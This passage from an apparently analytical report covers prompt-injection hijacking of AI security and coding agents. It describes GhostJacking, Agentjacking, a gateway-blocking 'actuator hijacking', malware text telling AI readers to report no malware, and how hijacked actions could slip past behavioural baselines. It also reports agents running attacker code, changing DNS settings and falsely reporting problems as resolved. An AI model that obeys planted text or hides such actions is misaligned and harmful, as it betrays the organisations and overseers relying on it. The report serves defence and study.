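The agent may also report the attempt. Opus detected planted text in 80% of the *LogJack* trials. If that chance applied independently to each attempt, only 0.8% of intruders would get through three attempts undetected. Detection helps the defenders only if it alerts a person or triggers a restriction. The models that were easiest to hijack hardly ever detected the planted text, so retrying is least risky against them, though they also take the fewest attempts.

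An intruder logged in to a console with a stolen account can read an error message, correct the mistake and try again. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three actions works 95% of the time. All three then work about 86% of the time without retries, and about 99% of the time with one independent retry per action. Retrying can help with temporary faults and the intruder's own mistakes, but not if the account lacks permission or a second administrator refuses the request.

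### How far newer models change the picture

The models in these experiments are old by late 2026. Pasquini and colleagues used versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025. Anthropic announced its latest models in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Both were published about seven months after the *LogJack* tests.

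In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 3.77% of indirect attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Its 2.87% failure rate is about a quarter lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, if the two tests are comparable. GPT-6 Sol failed against only 0.01% of direct attacks, so text in outside material remains the harder problem.

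Anthropic's models have improved too. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic figures in which attackers who adapted their text while attacking coding agents succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result yet on an injection test by the security company Gray Swan.

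These figures make values of 0.5 or 0.9 for p look too high for an agent that uses a recent leading model. The high rates for Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and gpt-4o-mini remain relevant to organisations that use those models, but they should not serve as estimates for security agents in general.

However, a low rate in one kind of test doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. Sonnet 4.6 had a hijack rate of zero in *LogJack*, but in a Gray Swan test covering 19 scenarios, attackers succeeded against it about 14% of the time with a single attempt, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results. The rate in that test was about 18% for Opus 4.6 and 0.1% for the newer Mythos Preview. When Sonnet 4.6 ran as a browser agent without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts, VentureBeat reports. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test but often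 failed when it controlled a graphical interface.

Anthropic's published rates come from browsers, coding tools and other general agents, and OpenAI's rate is an average across its own test environments. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a working system. Neither company's rates measure how often an agent reading security logs is hijacked. Such an agent might be harder to hijack because log records have a regular structure, or easier because evidence of attacks is normal in logs and planted advice can look like part of the job.

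Even at GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, an outsider who made 20 independent attempts would have about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once. An attack that needed three independent steps to succeed, each at that rate, would work about 0.002% of the time. Under these assumptions, multi-step control of the newer models is very unlikely, but an outsider who keeps trying could still trigger a single action.

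Safeguards outside the model can lower the attack success rate much further. VentureBeat reports that 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded without these safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. An organisation that builds its own security agent can't assume the agent has the same protection as the developer's browser product.

Safeguards may also change which model reads the logs. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), the blogger paddo reports that in every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, the safeguards had handed the task to a fallback model. Fable's safeguards cover cybersecurity, so a security agent, which reads about attacks all day, may trigger the fallback more often than other agents do. Organisations that defend networks can apply to use Mythos, which has fewer of these restrictions. Tests of a Fable-based security agent should include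 the fallback model, because an intruder may face that model instead.

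## Demonstrations on working systems and attacks seen in practice

In a real attack, planted text must survive a working logging system, an agent must retrieve it, and the agent's action must take effect. Success rates on prepared logs don't measure these steps. Researchers demonstrated more of them in 2026, and in one study, text in a log caused a security system to block its own network's gateway.

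### From a log entry to a firewall rule

Xuan Dong Nguyen calls this attack "actuator hijacking", after the part of a machine that carries out an action. Earlier research on SOCs mostly measured whether planted text made a model mislabel an attack or give bad advice. Nguyen counted harmful actions on a deployed detection-and-response system, in which a language model read the logs and its decisions changed the firewall.

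The intruder in this study has no access to the SOC and can only cause activity that a monitored machine records. This could be an outsider who tries to log in to a public server or someone who controls an employee's laptop, but not someone with a stolen analyst account.

Nguyen ran eight attack scenarios of four kinds. Without defences, the system carried out a harmful action in three of them. In one, it blocked the network's gateway, the device that connects an organisation's machines to other networks.

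Blocking the gateway can cut those machines off from the internet, which harms the victim but doesn't let the intruder in. An intruder who already controls one of the machines may lose contact with it. Blocking the gateway would suit someone who wants to disrupt the organisation, perhaps to extort money. But even an outsider could try to do that without the agent, by flooding the organisation's internet connection with junk traffic. Someone with a stolen account that can change firewall rules could block the gateway directly.

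Three in eight is 37.5%, but with so few scenarios the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 76%. Even that range holds only if the scenarios are a fair sample of what intruders would try. Nguyen acknowledges that the study covers one model in one deployment. The study is good evidence that the complete attack is possible, but a poor basis for estimating p at another organisation.

Nguyen's defence checks where each part of a proposed action came from. If the model proposes blocking an address, that address must come from a trusted field the system extracted from the log, not from the model's free-text reasoning. With the full defence, none of the eight scenarios ended in a harmful action, though the confidence interval for that rate extends to 37%. Nguyen counted hijacks after the defence's checks, so the planted text may still have influenced the model in some scenarios.

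This is stricter than the format check that Koutidis and colleagues used, because it would reject an address that appears only in planted text. But the address in a genuine field can still be the wrong one to block. Some gateways put their own address on traffic they forward, so a server's record of an outside attack may list the gateway as the source. A system that blocked the source of every attack would then block the gateway, even without planted text. A list of addresses the system must never block would prevent this.

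### Blocked requests that still reached an agent

Unlike Nguyen's gateway block, an attack called GhostJacking gave the intruder access in a demonstration by Tenet Security, an Israeli start-up that sells protection against rogue AI agents. Tenet presented the attack at the DEF CON 34 security conference on 9 August 2026.

The main version involves Cloudflare, a company that filters and delivers traffic for websites. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes an attack that starts with no login and no machine inside the organisation:

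1. The outsider sends a web request that contains planted text. Cloudflare's firewall blocks the request and records the text in its log.
2. A member of staff asks an AI agent to review the blocked requests and fix any problems.
3. The agent reads the text, which resembles a finding from a security scanner, and "fixes" the supposed problem by changing the organisation's DNS settings. These settings tell other computers which servers handle a domain's web traffic and email.
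4. Web and email traffic can now go to the attacker.

The agent needed permission to read the firewall's records and change settings in the Cloudflare account. Tenet demonstrated the attack on Cursor, an AI coding tool. It also worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. The agent then reported the problem as resolved, so an analyst who relied on its summary would have had no reason to check the settings.

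The DNS change is far more useful to an outsider than a blocked gateway, because someone who receives an organisation's email could request password-reset links from other services and take over accounts. The outsider might then have no further use for the agent. A thief who already had a Cloudflare administrator's login could change the same settings without any planted text.

SC Media identifies the model in Claude Code as Sonnet 4.6, which never issued the planted command in *LogJack*'s 160 trials. That is compatible with Tenet's result, because *LogJack* tested 32 fixed texts in an artificial setting, whereas Tenet needed only one text that worked. In Tenet's test, a person had also asked the agent to deal with the event. If Tenet made just ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 56% to almost 100%.

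Cursor and Claude Code are general coding tools, so GhostJacking doesn't show that a commercial SOC product would fail in the same way. Microsoft's triage agent doesn't have permission to change DNS settings. But reviewing blocked requests is ordinary security work, and a company that connects a coding tool to its firewall for that purpose has in effect built its own security agent. Jeff Brown, a faculty member at the research firm IANS, makes this point in *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), and says the danger begins when one agent can both read a security log and change live systems.

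Tenet also attacked agents that read records from Datadog, a monitoring service, and Sentry, which collects software errors.

| Service | What the outsider used | Agent that acted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | A request that the firewall blocked | Cursor or Claude Code | Changed DNS settings |
| Datadog | A key exposed on a website | Claude Code | Ran the attacker's program and sent out cloud credentials |
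| Sentry | A project key exposed in public code | Cursor | Ran the attacker's program |

The Sentry version passed through two agents. Sentry's own agent, Seer, read the false error report and reported the attacker's remedy as its own finding. Cursor then acted on Seer's analysis and ran the program. A read-only triage agent in a SOC could mislead a containment agent in the same way.

Tenet used one AI session to develop an attack on another. The attacking session learned something from each refusal about what the target would accept, and it eventually succeeded. Tenet called this "a controlled lab test", according to SecurityWeek. An outsider could rehearse an attack the same way on their own copy of the tool.

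### How many organisations GhostJacking could affect

According to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, all the reported GhostJacking attacks were controlled laboratory tests. Tenet showed what an agent with these permissions would do, but didn't take over a real organisation's domain.

News coverage made the threat sound broader. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens by claiming that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. It also reports that 42% of those companies use Cloudflare and 48% use Datadog. These figures count companies that use the services, and a company that uses Cloudflare is exposed to the DNS attack only if it has also connected an agent that can read the logs and change the settings.

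Tenet's narrower count is more useful. It found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, including six in the Fortune 500. Tenet may have missed others, since an outsider can't easily see how a company has configured its agents. Some of the 48 may require approval before an agent changes anything.

Tenet reported the attacks to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry in June. It says the companies fixed what they could but cannot fix the underlying pattern on their side. It first advises customers to deny agents outbound network access by default. This would stop an agent from downloading an attacker's program or sending credentials to the attacker's server. It would do less against the Cloudflare attack, because an agent that manages Cloudflare settings needs a connection to Cloudflare. Requiring a person to approve each command would help there, if the person checked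 the DNS change itself.

IANS also quotes advice that people should review alerts and logs without first passing them through a language model. A SOC could do this for a few sensitive cases, but if it did so for every alert, it would lose most of the time the agent was meant to save.

### Coding agents that ran a stranger's code

Two months before GhostJacking, Tenet tested a related attack, which it called Agentjacking, on agents already in use at real organisations.

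The attack relies on a key that lets a website send error reports to Sentry but not read them. Sentry documents the key as safe to include in a website's public code. Muncaster (2026) explains in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that an outsider can use it to submit a false error report with a planted fix. When a developer later asks a coding agent to resolve outstanding errors, the agent may read the report and run the attacker's program with the developer's full privileges.

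The outsider needs no password, but a developer must start the agent, and the agent must have command-line access. Tenet reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes this as the rate in controlled tests and adds that the agents ran the code even when Tenet's researchers told them to ignore untrusted data.

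Tenet's best-known figure, 2,388, is the number of organisations with exposed keys that accepted false reports, whether or not an agent ran anything. Many companies that use Sentry may have no agent connected to it, or may require approval for commands. Multiplying 2,388 by the 85% success rate would therefore greatly overstate the likely number of victims.

Confirmed executions are fewer than the 2,388 exposed organisations, and the accounts differ on what was counted. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) refers to more than 100 agents that acted on planted errors in controlled testing, with confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that assistants at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's test code, which is a different claim because one organisation may have several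 agents. Neither figure can be divided by 2,388 to get a success rate, because that would count organisations Tenet never fully tested as failures.

Even on the more cautious wording, Agentjacking is the strongest evidence that an outsider can use an agent's authority at a working organisation without a login. The agents and the developers' permissions were real. Tenet used a harmless program to confirm that the attack had worked, so it did not demonstrate the theft of passwords and cloud keys, which a malicious program could have carried out.

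For an outsider, that theft could matter more than control of the agent. A developer's machine may hold keys to cloud services and private code, and an intruder who copied those keys could keep using them after the agent had finished its task. The hijacking would then have led to stolen credentials, giving the intruder the access that others in this comparison get through phone calls, infostealers or fake login pages.

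Many security agents have no command line, so they give attackers a less direct path to credentials. The result would apply to an agent that can run scripts on other machines, and the damage could be greater than on one developer's computer.

Coding agents can also be used for defence. Friendly Fire, research by the AI Now Institute, showed that attackers could turn agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI against users who asked them to check untrusted code for security problems.

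According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged Tenet's report but declined to fix the root problem, calling it "technically not defensible". It added a filter for one specific piece of text in Tenet's test, but other wording could get past such a filter. Sentry can't easily tell a false error report from a real one, because the service exists to accept reports from software running on strangers' computers.

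### Planted text in a production SIEM

The Tenet attacks used services that pass records to an agent fairly directly. A SIEM may shorten, split or rewrite the same text first, so an attack that works against Sentry might fail in a SOC.

LevelBlue, a security company, describes three demonstrations in which an agent read log files from a database. In one, the agent summarised web server logs for a SOC. All three were proofs of concept, and none went as far as misusing tools. They are more like Pandey and Bhujang's experiments on misleading summaries than Nguyen's attack on a firewall.

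The design of Seymour's DEF CON 34 study, carried out at Salesforce, would fill much of this gap. Seymour catalogues which attacker-controlled fields survive entry into a production SIEM, tests whether text in each field reaches an agent and steers it, and separates realistic effects from theoretical ones. The published abstract gives no success rates, so the study cannot yet narrow the range for p. Its results would be especially useful to organisations with several layers of log processing, where an outsider's text has the most chances to be lost.

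### Malicious prompts in real attacks

Criminals have tried to influence AI tools too. In a presentation for the Black Hat Asia 2026 security conference, Nakajima (2026) cites a malware sample that the security company Check Point described in 2025. The sample contained text that told any AI reading it to report that it had found no malware. This doesn't show that the text ever worked, and a false verdict on a file would give an attacker much less than control over response actions.

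Nakajima also cites a reported success in manipulating AI summaries meant for a SOC. Comments in a script contained instructions for the system to ignore malicious logs. An intruder must already be able to run scripts on a machine to use this method, and gains concealment rather than access to another system.

The largest published count of real cases comes from CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report. CrowdStrike says attackers "exploited legitimate GenAI tools at more than 90 organizations" in 2025 by injecting malicious prompts that generated commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency.

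Some coverage changed what CrowdStrike had said. OODA Loop headlined its article *Adversaries hijacked AI security tools at 90+ organizations*, but the opening sentence refers to "legitimate AI tools", and CrowdStrike's announcement doesn't describe them as security tools. Legitimate AI tools could include chat assistants, coding agents and many other products, so the 90 organisations can't be counted as 90 cases of hijacked defensive agents.

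CrowdStrike's description also leaves it unclear what access the intruders had at the start. They may have been outsiders who planted text for a tool to read, or they may have already been running programs on a machine and given a prompt directly to an AI tool installed there. In the second case, the tool would mainly have saved them the effort of writing commands, so they would have gained much less from hijacking it than the attacker in Agentjacking, who started outside.

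The cases show that attackers will misuse an organisation's own AI when it helps them reach something valuable. They went after credentials and cryptocurrency, which they could use or sell, whereas isolating a laptop would give them nothing of comparable resale value.

### No confirmed misuse of response permissions

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an intruder misusing a security agent's response permissions. Confirming one would require evidence that an intruder's text reached the agent, that the agent acted on it, and that the action affected a real organisation outside a test. Nguyen's study and Tenet's demonstrations were research, and CrowdStrike's announcement doesn't identify any response action by a hijacked security agent.

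OODA Loop similarly concludes that agents that can change infrastructure have not yet been exploited "in production at scale". That wording allows for isolated cases, but the excerpt describes none. OODA Loop also says that every compromised tool in CrowdStrike's count could read data and that none could rewrite a firewall rule. CrowdStrike's announcement doesn't give the tools' permissions, so this claim deserves less weight than the count.

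Two explanations for the lack of confirmed cases are that attackers have easier routes, and that hijackings happen without anyone recognising them.

### Whether attackers have easier routes

Plenty of evidence shows that attackers have easier routes than hijacking a defensive agent. CrowdStrike reports that intrusions now move through trusted identities, cloud systems and online business applications. The reported Stryker attack needed an administrator's account, and UNC3944 gained access by deceiving help desk staff. An intruder who can do either has little reason to wait for a security agent to read a malicious log entry.

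Outsiders can also exploit ordinary software flaws. CrowdStrike found that 67% of the vulnerabilities exploited by groups linked to China gave immediate access to a system. For an intruder who wants a foothold, exploiting such a flaw is more useful than hijacking an agent that can isolate machines, even if both attacks are equally likely to succeed.

Suitable targets may be scarce as well. Most respondents to Darktrace's survey did not let AI act without human oversight. An outsider usually can't tell which organisations do, or which of those have an agent that reads a field the outsider can write to. Some of the products are also very new. Microsoft announced the general release of its Perception agents only in November 2026, so there has been little time for attacks to happen, be investigated and be published.

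But easier routes don't explain everything. An outsider with no stolen account could easily have started Agentjacking, using only a public key. Hijacking security agents could also become an easy route if companies gave them the command-line access that developers give coding agents. The explanation depends on agents' current permissions and would weaken as organisations gave them more authority.

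### Whether hijackings go unnoticed

A successful hijacking may look like an ordinary mistake by the agent. Several models in *LogJack* issued dangerous commands even on harmless logs, so an analyst who found a strange action might reasonably blame the model and reverse the action without searching the logs for planted text.

The lack of public cases is better evidence against frequent disruptive hijackings than against frequent suppressed alerts, because disruption is much harder to miss. Staff would notice a blocked gateway within minutes because their connections would stop working, although they might not identify the cause. Customer complaints or missing email would probably reveal a diverted domain, unless the attacker passed the traffic on, while a wrongly closed alert may have no visible effect.

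An organisation that identifies a hijacking may not disclose it. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and the NSA issued ten voluntary practices in October for handling incidents with AI agents, covering detection and reporting. If organisations adopt them, investigators should become more likely to look for an agent's role in an incident, and a continued absence of reported cases would be stronger evidence than it is now that hijackings are rare.

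A simple calculation shows how much depends on the chance of publication. Suppose that n hijackings have occurred and that each independently has a chance r of becoming public. The chance that none has become public is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If one hijacking in ten becomes public, the chance that all of them stay hidden is about 12% for 20 hijackings and less than 5% for 29. If only one in a hundred becomes public, the chance is about 82% for 20 hijackings and doesn't fall below 5% until there are 299. Nobody knows the real proportion, r, so the absence of a public case could be consistent with dozens or even hundreds of hijackings, though it gives no reason to think that they have happened.

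For disruptive response actions, the better-supported explanation is that attackers have easier routes. Many intrusions by other means are documented, and the effects of a hijacking would usually be visible. For suppressed alerts, it is harder to tell whether attackers are using easier routes or their hijackings are going unnoticed. An intruder with a stolen account may not need to suppress an alert, but suppressing one removes the most likely reason for anyone to investigate.

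## Whether hijacked actions pass as routine and what the logs keep

An intruder who holds a capable stolen account has little reason to hijack an agent unless doing so attracts less attention. Hijacking might attract less because defenders expect a security agent to isolate machines and close alerts, so one more isolation may blend in. But an agent can also leave a record of what it read, why it acted and which tools it called, which is more evidence than most intruders would want to leave. Whether the blending in or the record matters more depends on what the SOC's monitoring compares and whether anyone reads the records.

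### How monitoring learns what is normal

Many SOCs look for intruders by comparing an account's activity with a behavioural baseline, a statistical profile of what the account usually does. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* describes the method in Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM. Sentinel builds profiles of users, machines, network addresses and applications from their logs. It compares a user's activity with that user's history, their peers and the whole organisation. It identifies peers by shared security groups and mailing lists, giving smaller groups more weight. It then scores each activity from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most abnormal.

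Microsoft says the baselines cover between 10 days and six months. Activity that is common across an organisation does not count as abnormal, even if it is new for one person. For example, Sentinel would not flag a first sign-in from an unusual location at a company that relies on suppliers around the world. For Amazon's cloud, Microsoft also profiles identities that belong to software and marks signs such as a new country, an uncommon internet provider, an unusual action or an abnormal number of operations.

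Suppose a security agent isolates an average of six laptops a day. If the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events, its standard deviation is the square root of 6, or about 2.4. An alarm set at three standard deviations above the average would not trigger until the agent isolated 14 laptops in a day, so an intruder could add seven isolations on an average day without triggering it. For an analyst who isolates one laptop in a five-day week, or 0.2 a day, the same rule would trigger an alarm at the second isolation in one day. These numbers are invented to illustrate why extra activity is harder to detect on a busy account than on a quiet one. In this example, the agent offers an intruder no advantage for a single isolation, which would pass unnoticed under either account.

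An intruder who wants to stay hidden is also limited to actions the agent already takes often. If the agent isolates a central server for the first time, or changes a setting it has never changed before, that could stand out. The GhostJacking attack changed a company's DNS settings, which would be unusual for an agent that only triages alerts but routine for one that manages those settings every day.

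A hijacked agent has an advantage at sign-in because it is still the organisation's own agent, connecting from its usual place with its usual credentials. A thief with an analyst's password has to match that analyst's usual location and device, and Microsoft can check for unfamiliar sign-in properties and known attacker IP addresses while a person is signing in. The thief can reduce the agent's advantage by using a residential proxy, and may remove it by working through the analyst's own laptop.

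Microsoft also builds baselines for agents that have their own identity in Entra. Its warning signs include access to unfamiliar resources, a spike in sign-ins, failed attempts to reach forbidden resources, and a sign-in on behalf of a user whose account already looks compromised. The checks all run offline, after the activity, and most are better suited to detecting a stolen agent token than a hijacked agent. A hijacked agent would probably trigger none of them if it isolated an ordinary laptop using permissions it already has and systems it accesses every day.

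An intruder who already holds a suitable account would still prefer the agent only if it greatly reduced the loss from exposure. The earlier worked example valued an action at 10 and gave the account a 95% chance of success. If hijacking works 2.87% of the time, the rate OpenAI reported for indirect injection against GPT-6 Sol, the reduction would have to exceed 10 × (0.95 − 0.0287), or about 9.2, which is nearly the full value of the action.

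### When ordinary agents look like intruders

Besides behavioural baselines, EDR products have rules against particular actions, regardless of who or what performs them. AI agents break these rules often enough for vendors to notice.

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) analysed seven days of data from Windows machines in June 2026 and found that coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex were triggering rules that Sophos had written to catch human intruders. Counted by machine, 56.2% of the blocked activity involved attempts to reach stored credentials, and another 28.8% involved running suspicious commands or programs. One widely used add-on decrypted a web browser's saved data so that an agent could control the browser. Sophos thinks this was almost certainly harmless, even though the rule is meant to block that behaviour.

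In another case, Codex tried to download a legitimate Python installer with a built-in Windows tool that attackers often misuse, and Sophos blocked the attempt. Over the next ten minutes, the agent tried several variations and then switched to a second Windows tool, which Sophos also blocked. Such persistence used to be a good sign that a person was at the keyboard.

These results are evidence against the idea that defenders' software ignores what AI agents do. They apply most directly to security agents that run scripts on other machines, where EDR would monitor the commands. They apply less directly to an agent that asks a management console to isolate a laptop, because it uses the product's own function and doesn't need to run a suspicious command on the laptop. Sophos did not test hijacked agents. It reported shares of rule hits, not the proportion of agents that triggered a rule, and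 described its work as a first pass over a short period.

Adjusting detection rules to reduce these false alarms may help an intruder. Sophos has changed a rule more than five years old because agents were writing commands in a style that once suggested an attack. It expects to tune other rules to allow for known agents, but to leave some in place because the behaviour is risky whoever is responsible. An exemption based on an agent's name would still apply after the agent was hijacked, whereas one limited to a particular command and purpose would cover fewer of an intruder's actions.

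### Why 94.1% noise matters

In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from customers of Intezer, Fishbein's employer, whose platform triages alerts automatically. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, involved AI tools and agents. The monthly number of these AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026.

Intezer classed 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, meaning legitimate activity that triggered a rule. Another 5.8% were real risks that involved no compromise, such as a coding agent running with its permission prompts switched off. The remaining 0.02%, about 15 alerts, were real attacks, and an organisation's own agent caused none of the confirmed compromises. The attacks Fishbein describes were mainly phishing emails that used the names of well-known AI companies.

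About one in 5,000 of these alerts points to a real attack. Analysts who see that many false alarms may reasonably start dismissing alerts, and one about a hijacked security agent could arrive in the same queue. CrowdStrike says AI agents trigger 2.5 times as many detection leads as humans, so the queue may get longer.

The 94.1% figure covers alerts about AI use across whole companies, much of it by software developers, and very few of those alerts may have involved security agents. It therefore doesn't measure how likely a SOC is to overlook a hijacking. It is also weak evidence that hijackings are rare. If planted text led an agent to do something that looked like normal work, and nobody found the text, the alert could have been classified as noise. A hijacked agent that broke no rule would also not have produced an alert.

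### The traces each route leaves

Suppose two intruders each want to isolate the same server. One has an analyst's password, and the other is an outsider who plants text in a web server's log. The table lists the traces each would leave if the organisation had switched on the relevant logging.

| Step | Stolen analyst account | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | A sign-in with a time, device, network address and approximate location | A web request containing the planted text, with a time and network address |
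| Choosing the server | Searches and page views under the analyst's name | The agent's searches, the records it retrieved and its stated reasoning |
| Isolating it | A console action under the analyst's name, with a typed comment | A tool call under the agent's identity |
| Afterwards | Any new login device, account or mailbox rule the intruder added | The agent's report, and the planted text until the log expires |

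Neither trail necessarily identifies the intruder, who can use a proxy in either attack. The planted text is still unusually strong evidence of an attack once someone finds it. If an analyst's account isolates a server, the analyst may have made a mistake, but text in a web request that tells an AI system to isolate a server has few innocent explanations. The text may also show what the intruder wanted, even if the agent refused.

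This evidence should deter someone with a stolen account more than an outsider, because the outsider has no account to lose. So c in the earlier formula is likely to be higher for the person with the stolen account.

### What products record, and for how long

Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI product for security staff, can send records to Purview, Microsoft's auditing and data protection service, if the customer opts in. Microsoft says the audit log then covers administrators' changes, including those to agents and their triggers, and basic facts about each interaction, such as its time and type. The default retention period is 180 days, which customers can extend. The text of prompts and responses is available only through a separate part of Purview, with its own policies and permissions. A customer that set up only the basic log could learn when an agent had run but not what it had read.

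A Security Administrator can also switch the logging off again, so an intruder with that account might stop the collection of later evidence. A hijacked triage agent with only the permissions Microsoft lists for it could not do this.

In Microsoft's Defender portal, the triage agent assigns each alert to itself, tags the incident and explains its verdict. Staff can open a diagram of the steps that led to the verdict. They need at least the same permissions as the agent to see its results, and Microsoft tells customers to check that the people monitoring the agent have them. If the customer removes the agent, the history of incidents it handled remains. For agents managed through its Agent 365 service, Microsoft says Purview can also audit exchanges with tools and other agents. Those records would help an investigator trace a false conclusion from one agent to the next.

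Google's triage agent shows analysts a timeline of each investigation and lists a repeated investigation as a separate entry. An administrator must enable audit logging separately before staff can search Google Cloud for requests to start or open an investigation. CrowdStrike provides execution traces, audit logs and a version history for the agents its customers build. Neither company's product page gives a retention period.

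Different retention periods can leave investigators with a record of what an agent did but not what caused it. Microsoft keeps risk detections for agents for up to 90 days, half as long as its default audit log. Suppose a company keeps web server logs for 30 days and discovers a strange isolation after 60. The audit log would still contain the agent's action, but the planted text might survive only if the agent's record included it. A company that lets its agent take response actions should keep the logs the agent reads for at least as long as the record of those actions.

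Records can also be incomplete for reasons outside the customer's control. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) reports that a flaw, which Microsoft has since fixed, left gaps in the audit log of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its general office assistant.

### Whose name appears in the log

An agent that has its own identity acts under that identity in the logs, but if it runs with an employee's credentials, its actions may be logged under the name of someone who knew nothing about them. Fishbein sees the same problem with coding agents. Activity that an employee didn't know about used to suggest that an intruder had taken over the machine, but now investigators must first check whether an AI tool was responsible.

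Microsoft has added a field to Entra's audit records that shows whether an agent or an ordinary account started or performed an action. Staff can also filter sign-ins to show only agents. Without the audit field, the distinction is easy to miss because Entra logs an agent's identity as a service principal, the kind of account that ordinary software uses. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent Id* (2026) describes this shared format as convenient because a SOC can monitor agents with its existing methods.

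Log coverage also varies between agents from the same company. *Operational Notes on Microsoft Security Copilot Agents in Defender XDR*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, found records from only two agents in one activity table, the phishing triage agent and one that reviews access policies. It found none under the threat hunting agent's identity, even while that agent was running. Other logs may have recorded its activity, but an investigator who searched only that table could wrongly conclude that the agent had done nothing.

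Even when a log correctly names the agent, the action could have come from a hijacking or from someone who stole the agent's key. In a hijacking, the agent's history should include the investigation that led to the action and the text the agent read. A thief using the key from another program would leave no matching investigation, but might leave an unfamiliar network address or several failed requests. Investigators need both the agent's history and the logs of requests made under its identity to tell the two apart.

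Rerunning the investigation once isn't enough to show whether the text misled the agent. Microsoft warns that a model may respond differently to the same prompt tomorrow, so a second run that goes well doesn't prove that the text was harmless. Comparing several runs with the text to several without it would provide better evidence. The agent's stated reasons also help, although it may present an intruder's suggestion as its own conclusion.

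### Being recorded and being noticed

A record affects the outcome of an attack only if someone reads it in time, and many SOCs are already behind. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that large organisations receive more than 3,000 alerts a day and cites a survey in which two-thirds of SOC teams couldn't keep pace. In many organisations, nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports a lower average, 28%, from a survey of 250 security professionals by the vendor Prophet Security. In the same survey, 60% said that an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident.

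Automation reduces analysts' workload by keeping some alerts from reaching them. In Intezer's data, the platform automatically closed 81.7% of AI-related alerts and passed 5.4% to a human analyst, while the rest waited for follow-up. If alerts about hijacked agents were handled like the average alert in this group, a person would promptly see about one in 18. The real chance might be higher, since a platform should escalate the isolation of an important server more readily than a developer's software update.

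Defenders have one chance to stop an intruder on either route before any harm. The organisation can demand another check or refuse access when someone signs in with a stolen account. With a hijacked agent, the chance comes when the model reads the attacker's text, provided that it detects the attack and stops. After that, whether staff notice depends more on the type of action than on the route, since they will soon notice an isolated laptop but may never notice wrongly closed alerts.

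Regularly checking a random sample of the alerts an agent has closed would find some that an intruder caused it to close. If there were 10 of these among 1,000 closed alerts, a random sample of 50 would include at least one about 40% of the time. The reviewers would need to look at the original evidence, because the agent's summary could repeat the intruder's story. Alerts about the agent's own behaviour should go to a person or a separate system, so that the same text can't influence both the action and the review.

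### Ending each kind of access

Defenders shut out someone using a stolen account by resetting the password and ending the open sessions. Elastic's *Entra ID Protection*, guidance from a vendor of security monitoring software, also tells investigators to review login tokens and revoke them if necessary, because a token can remain valid after the password is reset. Defenders also search for any devices or accounts the intruder added. All this can be laborious, but most of it concerns one identity and whatever the intruder changed with it.

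Issuing new credentials would not end a hijacking, so defenders first have to stop the agent. They can use the pause button described in Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents*, or an administrator can disable the agent's identity in Entra, which prevents all its sign-ins. Marking the agent as compromised raises its risk level to high, but this blocks its access only if the organisation has already set up a policy to do so.

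Next, defenders have to keep the agent away from the planted text. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to block or strip the malicious source so the system can't retrieve it again, and to temporarily add stricter filters or human approval. If the agent has misused its tools, the centre recommends disabling them or making them read-only, and replacing the agent's tokens. One request can leave the text in several logs, so defenders have to search for other copies. They should save the original somewhere the agent can't read it, because it may be the best evidence.

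If the intruder has influenced an agent's memory, staff also have to reject the false lesson. Removing Microsoft's triage agent is a drastic way to do this because it deletes all the agent's feedback, including correct lessons. Staff must also review what the agent did under the intruder's influence, release any machines it isolated and reopen any alerts it wrongly closed.

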